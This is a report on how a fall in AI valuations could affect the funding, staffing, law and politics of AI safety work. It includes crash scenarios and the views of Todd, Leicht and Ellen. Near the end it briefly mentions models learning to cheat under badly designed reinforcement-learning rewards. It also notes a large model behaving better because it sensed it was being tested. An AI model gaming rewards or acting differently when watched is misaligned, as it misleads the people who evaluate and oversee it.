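FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, spread its risk further by raising commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from several supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Georgetown University research centre (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). These funders are less independent than they appear, since Open Philanthropy paid most of the cost of founding the Georgetown centre and Moskovitz has since joined the Survival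 and Flourishing Fund. The Astralis Foundation goes furthest to avoid dependence. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees.

Evaluators that test AI models also need access, which donors can't give them. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and internal information. A company could therefore weaken METR's work by restricting that access, without affecting its budget.

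Small grantees can lose funding for personal reasons. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a grant to an independent researcher because of his public statements, and its donors refused to pay the rest of the grant. A salaried employee would usually have more protection.

### Safety teams in growing companies

AI companies do much of the most advanced safety research, because their staff can study models before release and have the computing power to run large experiments. But no public count of safety staff allows a fair comparison between companies. One company may count people who block harmful chatbot answers, another only those who study future systems, and many researchers do both safety and product work.

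A company can close a safety team that it funds at its own discretion, even during a boom, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised 20%.

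OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, the same explanation Microsoft and Meta gave when they broke up ethics teams. Other departures make that explanation harder to accept in full. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff focused on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had left in protest, and his count depends on who counts as safety staff. In October 2024, the month investors valued the company at $157 billion, OpenAI also disbanded a team that advised on readiness for very advanced AI.

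The promise of computing power was similar to the 5% set aside by the American genome programme, but weaker, because no outsider could check or enforce it. Some of the expertise survived because Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. He could do this because a rival was growing and wanted people like him, which might not be true in a downturn.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three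 said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, but evaluators need information that companies would prefer to keep private. On either account, the dismissals had nothing to do with a shortage of money.

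Anthropic's ownership structure could protect its safety teams from shareholders who want to cut safety research to raise profits. The co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so other shareholders could not outvote them. The co-founders keep this control even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. But the arrangement does not require anyone to spend a minimum amount on safety, and it doesn't protect the company from running short of cash.

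Anthropic's bills are so large that it could have to cut spending. Its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although much of that was a one-off charge. Zinner, citing the company's prospectus, puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Such contracts are hard to get out of, so if Anthropic had to save money quickly, salaries would be easier to cut, and it would have to decide how much of the saving should come from safety staff.

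### Government institutes

Government institutes depend on ministers and legislatures for their money, so they don't lose funding directly when AI shares fall. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the £100 million taskforce of 2023, kept its funding when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, probably because both main parties supported work on AI safety. The new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Its budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million.

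The British effort has since taken private money as well. The institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research, has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and charities. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If Nvidia delivers, its contribution will average $50 million a year, equal to more than half the institute's own budget, and British research will depend partly on Nvidia's profits.

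The Biden administration announced the American institute in November 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its first year. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, his administration removed "safety" from the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration also made CAISI the government's main contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing, and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities, so the work partly survived under a new name, much as European genome ethics did.

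CAISI now also works with the research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation on AI Forge. The programme pays American universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of research on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control. One-year grants make hiring difficult because a doctoral student needs support for several years. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027 and could increase CAISI's funding, but the president's appointees will still decide what it does.

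### Laws that require safety work

Companies now have to do some safety work whether or not their managers value it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects staff who report dangers.

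New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's 2026 law as the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

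The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws guarantee a few jobs, since someone has to run the tests, investigate incidents and write the reports. Unlike the law behind the genome programme, none of them sets a minimum budget, so a company could comply with a small team that does little original research. The Illinois audits will create a market for outside evaluators, but the audited companies will be the customers. An auditor that depends on two or three of them could lose much of its income if it writes a harsh report.

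A revenue threshold could exempt a company just as it gets into trouble, though it is unlikely to exempt the largest ones. Anthropic's revenue would have to fall 89% from its 2025 level, or more than 98% from its annual rate in early 2026, to drop below the $500 million threshold. Google and Meta have far too much other revenue to be exempted. The danger is greater with smaller developers. If one with $800 million in revenue lost 40% of its sales, it would be left with $480 million and would escape the strictest rules, although its models might be as dangerous as before.

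California's law limits this risk in two ways. It counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, so a developer whose sales collapsed in 2028 would keep its full duties until 2029. Smaller developers of the most advanced models also have to report incidents and publish basic information. The EU's rules have no revenue threshold for these duties, so a small company that trained a large enough model would have to meet them.

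The laws depend on politics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override those state laws, and legislators might loosen the rules to help a struggling industry.

### A 50% fall in AI valuations

To show where a crash would hurt most, this calculation assumes that the value of every AI company falls by half and stays there for at least a year. It starts from Anthropic's offer price of $83 and OpenAI's March valuation, and ignores taxes, dilution and shares already sold. The figures are in billions of dollars.

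| Holding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledged shares | 111.6 | 55.8 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70.3 | 35.1 |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | 221.5 | 110.8 |

All three would still be far larger than current safety spending. If the co-founders gave away 5% of their pledged shares each year, and 10% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $558 million a year without a crash and $279 million a year after one. Both percentages are guesses. If only 2% of the gifts went to safety, the field would receive $112 million a year even without a crash. So the co-founders' choice of causes matters more to safety researchers than the share price.

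Organisations that already have staff to pay depend more on existing grants. The next table applies the same crash to the $1,852 million that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, assuming none of it is double-counted. In the partial case, a quarter of the wealth behind Coefficient and the eleven smaller funders moves with AI shares, and their other investments hold their value. Each of these funders cuts its grants by the same percentage that its wealth falls. The OpenAI Foundation keeps its grants steady because they are a small part of its stake. In the full case, every funder halves its giving. The other two rows show what would happen if Coefficient left the field, as MacArthur left nuclear security. The figures are in millions of dollars.

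| Case | Coefficient | OpenAI Foundation | Other eleven | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in 2026 | 1,000 | 250 | 602 | 1,852 | |
| Crash, partial exposure | 875 | 250 | 527 | 1,652 | −11% |
| Crash, full exposure | 500 | 125 | 301 | 926 | −50% |
| Coefficient leaves, no crash | 0 | 250 | 602 | 852 | −54% |
| Coefficient leaves, full crash | 0 | 125 | 301 | 426 | −77% |

Losing Coefficient would reduce total funding slightly more than a crash that made every donor halve its grants. Even after such a crash, the total would be well above the $566 million of 2025, but organisations that had hired on the strength of their 2026 grants would still struggle. BlueDot, for instance, plans to grow from 20 people to about 50 within a year.

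The partial case may be too mild, because a fall of this size in AI shares would probably pull down other investments too. Donors might also cut by more than they had lost, as Open Philanthropy did when it paused most new commitments for a few months in 2022. But some grants already run for several years, and a donor with far more money than it spends could decide to give more during a crash.

No similar calculation is possible for company teams without their budgets. If its share price fell, Anthropic would keep the cash it has already raised, which Zinner puts at about $117 billion after fees. But the company had $70.7 billion in commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, and at half the share price it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount again. The crash would have almost no direct effect on government institutes, at least until it reduced tax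 revenue or companies stopped contributing to joint funds. Companies that remained above the thresholds would still have the same legal duties.

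## The dispute over whether an AI downturn would weaken or strengthen safety work

AI shares fell sharply twice in November 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% and ended nearly 12% below its October record. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared closer scrutiny of AI and delays in building data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reached a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

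Two weeks later, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in one week before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price that week, so investors were nervous about AI but had not given up on it.

The Bank of England is mainly worried about how the industry borrows. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), dated 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees came to slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*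 (2026) notes that this total measures obligations, not losses. It also explains that the financing is circular because a company can finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services, which makes it hard to tell who would lose money if the project failed.

The Bank did not forecast a crash, and it found the British financial system resilient. Estimates of the odds vary widely. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Nvidia option prices to estimate that the chip company had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. A reader who used a different options-market measure got about 5%.

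### Three kinds of downturn

Share prices can fall while the technology keeps improving. This seemed to happen in November, when investors worried about debt, data centres and politics while the models improved quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports data that Anthropic released on 4 December. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on an internal capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for its strongest released model. In a downturn of this kind, safety research would become more urgent while donors and companies had less to spend on it.

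If technical progress stalled, safety research would become less urgent, although people would still need to make existing models safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that progress could slow around 2030. He estimates that the largest training run cost up to about $5 million in 2020, and that companies then raised their spending roughly 300-fold in five years. Another such increase would bring the cost of one run to about $500 billion, which he thinks technology companies could not afford. He expects progress to taper off unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

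Politicians could also lose interest in AI while money and capabilities held up. Donors and companies could still pay for safety research, but government institutes could lose support and new laws would become unlikely. There was little sign of politicians losing interest in late 2026. The shares fell on 5 November because investors expected politicians to take more interest in AI.

### Whether less money would mean slower progress

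A fall in share prices could slow technical progress if AI companies need a constant supply of new funding to improve their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to doubt that they do in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. A company that can build leading models with training runs of that size might be able to keep doing so on a smaller budget.

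However, the final training run is only part of the cost. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which discusses a study by the evaluator METR. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and, by Tadepalli's account, that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would also have added computing power to test the extra ideas, and after allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement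 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour includes work by both people and AI:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

The formula gives a rough idea of what a funding cut would do.

| Research labour | Research computing | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
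| Unchanged | Halved | 73% of the old speed |
| Doubled | Halved | 107% |
| Halved | Halved | 50% |

The exponents are assumptions. The second row may be optimistic because AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so a company would need much more efficient models to double its AI labour with half the computing power.

Some algorithms also become more useful as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that could not afford bigger runs would miss such gains, though Davidson suspects this would not slow software progress much. On this evidence, a funding crash would probably slow AI progress, but by a smaller percentage than funding fell.

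### Poorer donors and discredited warnings

Todd argued that a crash would reduce safety researchers' funding and credibility at the same time. Many of their donors hold technology shares, and the donors' other investments would probably fall too, so he thought their capital might halve. People who had warned about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and it would become harder to persuade politicians to act. Todd also worried that organisations would cancel projects, critics would attack the field in the press, and demoralised colleagues would start to quarrel, which would attract more criticism.

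He did not think this reaction would be rational. If AI share prices halved, he might add a couple of years to his forecast for transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), but it would hardly change how much he thought people should spend on making it safe.

The FTX collapse and the fall in Meta's shares in 2022 support the financial half of his argument. They provide little evidence about the other half, because ChatGPT soon made warnings about AI seem more relevant.

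The best reply to Todd is that the field has become richer and its warnings more widely accepted since he wrote. Even if every funder on Manifund's list halved its giving, the total would be higher than in 2025. The Bank of England now expresses some of the same concerns as safety researchers. In its report warning about AI borrowing, it also wrote that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control AI agents, and that AI was making cyberattacks a greater threat to the financial system. A crash in AI shares would not make the Bank look foolish, because it had warned about that too.

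Todd would be wrong about funding if AI shares halved for a year and the main donors kept approving new grants at the same rate. If lawmakers also kept taking advice from the organisations that had given the strongest warnings, he would be wrong about credibility too.

### Experts who were right about the speed of AI

Anton Leicht worries more about credibility than about donors in *Bubble Politics*. He wrote the essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, when policymakers were asking what the model's apparent flop meant. He thinks AI can be as important as its supporters believe and still attract a lot of bad investment.

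Some of that investment is contradictory, because investors are backing a few countries that hope to run AI for the whole world while also paying for other countries to build their own data centres. These plans cannot both fully succeed. When one fails, nervous investors may also sell unrelated AI shares, and politicians may withdraw support that the industry relies on. Leicht expects the leading developers to survive this, because they have already secured much of the computing power they need for the next few years and many of their staff care about more than money.

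Leicht thinks AI policy is less secure. Specialists in advanced AI gained their influence by correctly predicting that the technology would move faster than most people expected. Policymakers keep memos and meeting notes, so after a crash they could compare the boldest forecasts with what happened. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would be especially vulnerable, since many depend on a belief in very rapid progress. He also expects populist politicians to use a crash as an excuse to dismiss serious claims about AI.

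The sell-off on 5 November, after the midterm elections, is evidence against part of this argument. Leicht expected politicians to lose interest in AI when share prices fell, but in this case their interest caused the fall. People can also object to a data centre near their homes without believing any forecast about superintelligence, and the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois will not lapse if an expert's argument is discredited.

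However, a legislator who wants to stop a data centre may have no interest in testing models for dangerous abilities, so Leicht could still be right about catastrophic risks even if AI remains a major political issue. Researchers could test this by counting how often legislators invited the same experts to testify in the year after a crash, and how many of the experts' proposals became law. If neither number fell, Leicht would have overestimated the damage.

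### A chance to restrict weakened companies

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research training programme AI Safety Camp, sees a crash as the best opportunity to restrict AI companies. He expects executives to be distracted by a shortage of money and to lose political influence, while journalists turn against them and the public becomes angry about the waste. Campaigners could then briefly win rules that the companies would normally be strong enough to block.

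Ellen admits that rules aimed specifically at human-level AI would become harder to pass, because people would doubt that anyone could build it. He would therefore work with groups that already have complaints about AI companies, including environmentalists, artists, badly treated workers and experts on disinformation. Together they could press for limits on computing power, restrictions on collecting people's data, worker protections and legal liability for harmful products. He has also suggested that, before selling a model, companies should have to specify what it is for and have independent auditors check their safety tests.

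Ellen thinks safety researchers are badly prepared for a crash. Many have become advisers inside institutions, assuming AI would rapidly become more capable. He wants donors to fund experienced organisers outside the field before a crash. He has changed his mind more than once about how likely a crash is, but he thinks one is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely.

The main objection is that the US government might rescue the companies. One reader told Ellen that Washington would support them because of competition with China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that companies that lost private investment could seek more defence contracts, while Chinese companies won customers with cheaper models. The US government would then have a strategic reason to protect its own industry, and Chatham House expected it to keep putting innovation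 ahead of regulation. The article wrongly suggested that language models had reached a plateau, but the political argument does not depend on that.

Ellen wrote that he would reconsider if a crash were followed by a large increase in military contracts, or by government funding on the scale of the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion American law to support semiconductors and research. In either case, the companies might keep their political influence despite losing private investors.

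Limits on computing power also look less effective than they did when Ellen proposed them. After Anthropic revealed how little computing power most of its models needed, backslashN, a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A limit of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Lawmakers could set a lower limit, but that would give more companies a reason to oppose it.

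### Time for safety research to catch up

Some people in the field would welcome a slowdown because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe before it becomes much more powerful. A downturn could also make research cheaper. Laid-off engineers might accept lower salaries from non-profits, and companies with spare data centres might rent out computing power at a discount.

Whether researchers would get more done depends on how much money they lost and how much time they gained. Suppose transformative AI is four years away and a crash delays it by two years, the longest delay Todd thought plausible for his own forecast. In the table, current safety funding is 100 units a year and costs stay the same.

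| Change in safety funding | Units a year | Years available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Cut by 11% | 89 | 6 | 534 |
| Cut by a third | 67 | 6 | 400 |
| Cut by half | 50 | 6 | 300 |

With a two-year delay, researchers could lose up to a third of their funding and still do as much work in total. If they lost half, salaries and other costs would have to fall by a quarter for them to do the same amount of work. If transformative AI were ten years away, the same delay would make up for a cut of only about 17%.

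These totals probably make the slower path look better than it would be. A team that closes in the first year will not benefit from the fifth and sixth, and its members may not come back. Research costs also might not fall much. Chatham House expected companies to lay off skilled staff and raise prices, so a research group could pay less for engineers but more for access to models. Cheap computing would depend on companies finishing their data centres, and the UBS estimate suggests that many might not.

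A shortage of money could also lead AI companies to train less safe models. Kaplan has argued against limiting pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. He thinks developers would turn to smaller models and much more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. A company that could no longer afford to pretrain large models might do the same.

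Anthropic has some early evidence that this would matter. It compared four models that had gone through the same later stages of training, and the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, according to 机器之心. The largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which could have made it behave better.

If share prices fell but capabilities kept rising at the same pace for a year or more, safety researchers would have less money and no extra time.

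### Preparations

Todd advises safety organisations to plan for a sudden loss of funding. The simplest plan is a cash reserve. If an organisation spends $6 million a year and its income falls by half, a reserve equal to one year's spending would let it keep all its staff for two years. But an organisation that saved 10% of its income would need nine years to build such a reserve, so donors would probably have to pay for it directly.

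Longer grants protect organisations in a similar way, but only if the donor sets the money aside at the start. FTX's promises of future payments became worthless when the company failed.

Some people also want donors to sell their AI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Others defend the shares as a hedge, because if AI advances quickly, donors will have more money just when safety research is most urgent. Todd shares the worry about conflicts of interest, but he estimated that a donor with no AI shares could give up more than 95% of the possible returns if AI came to dominate the economy. Selling some shares to fund reserves and long grants would be a reasonable compromise, because it would protect existing organisations while keeping part of the hedge.

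Advocates can prepare by supporting policies that make sense whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Leicht recommends separating the policy debate from the success of individual products, partly because some of the greatest risks come from models that companies use internally and never sell. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and stop at each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. He would base the limits mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan supports the idea but would rely more on tests of finished models, because pretraining loss does not reflect what they gain from reinforcement learning. Such limits do not depend on predicting when AI will advance, since companies would take longer to reach them if progress stalled.

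Todd and Leicht disagree about what advocates should say in public. Todd thinks they should acknowledge now that a crash is possible and avoid exaggerating what AI will soon do. Leicht thinks it is too late for this, because sceptics will quote any new caution as proof that the bubble is bursting. He advises people known for bold forecasts to say little after a crash until interest recovers. This might protect their reputations, but it could leave lawmakers without their advice just as a struggling industry asks for weaker rules.
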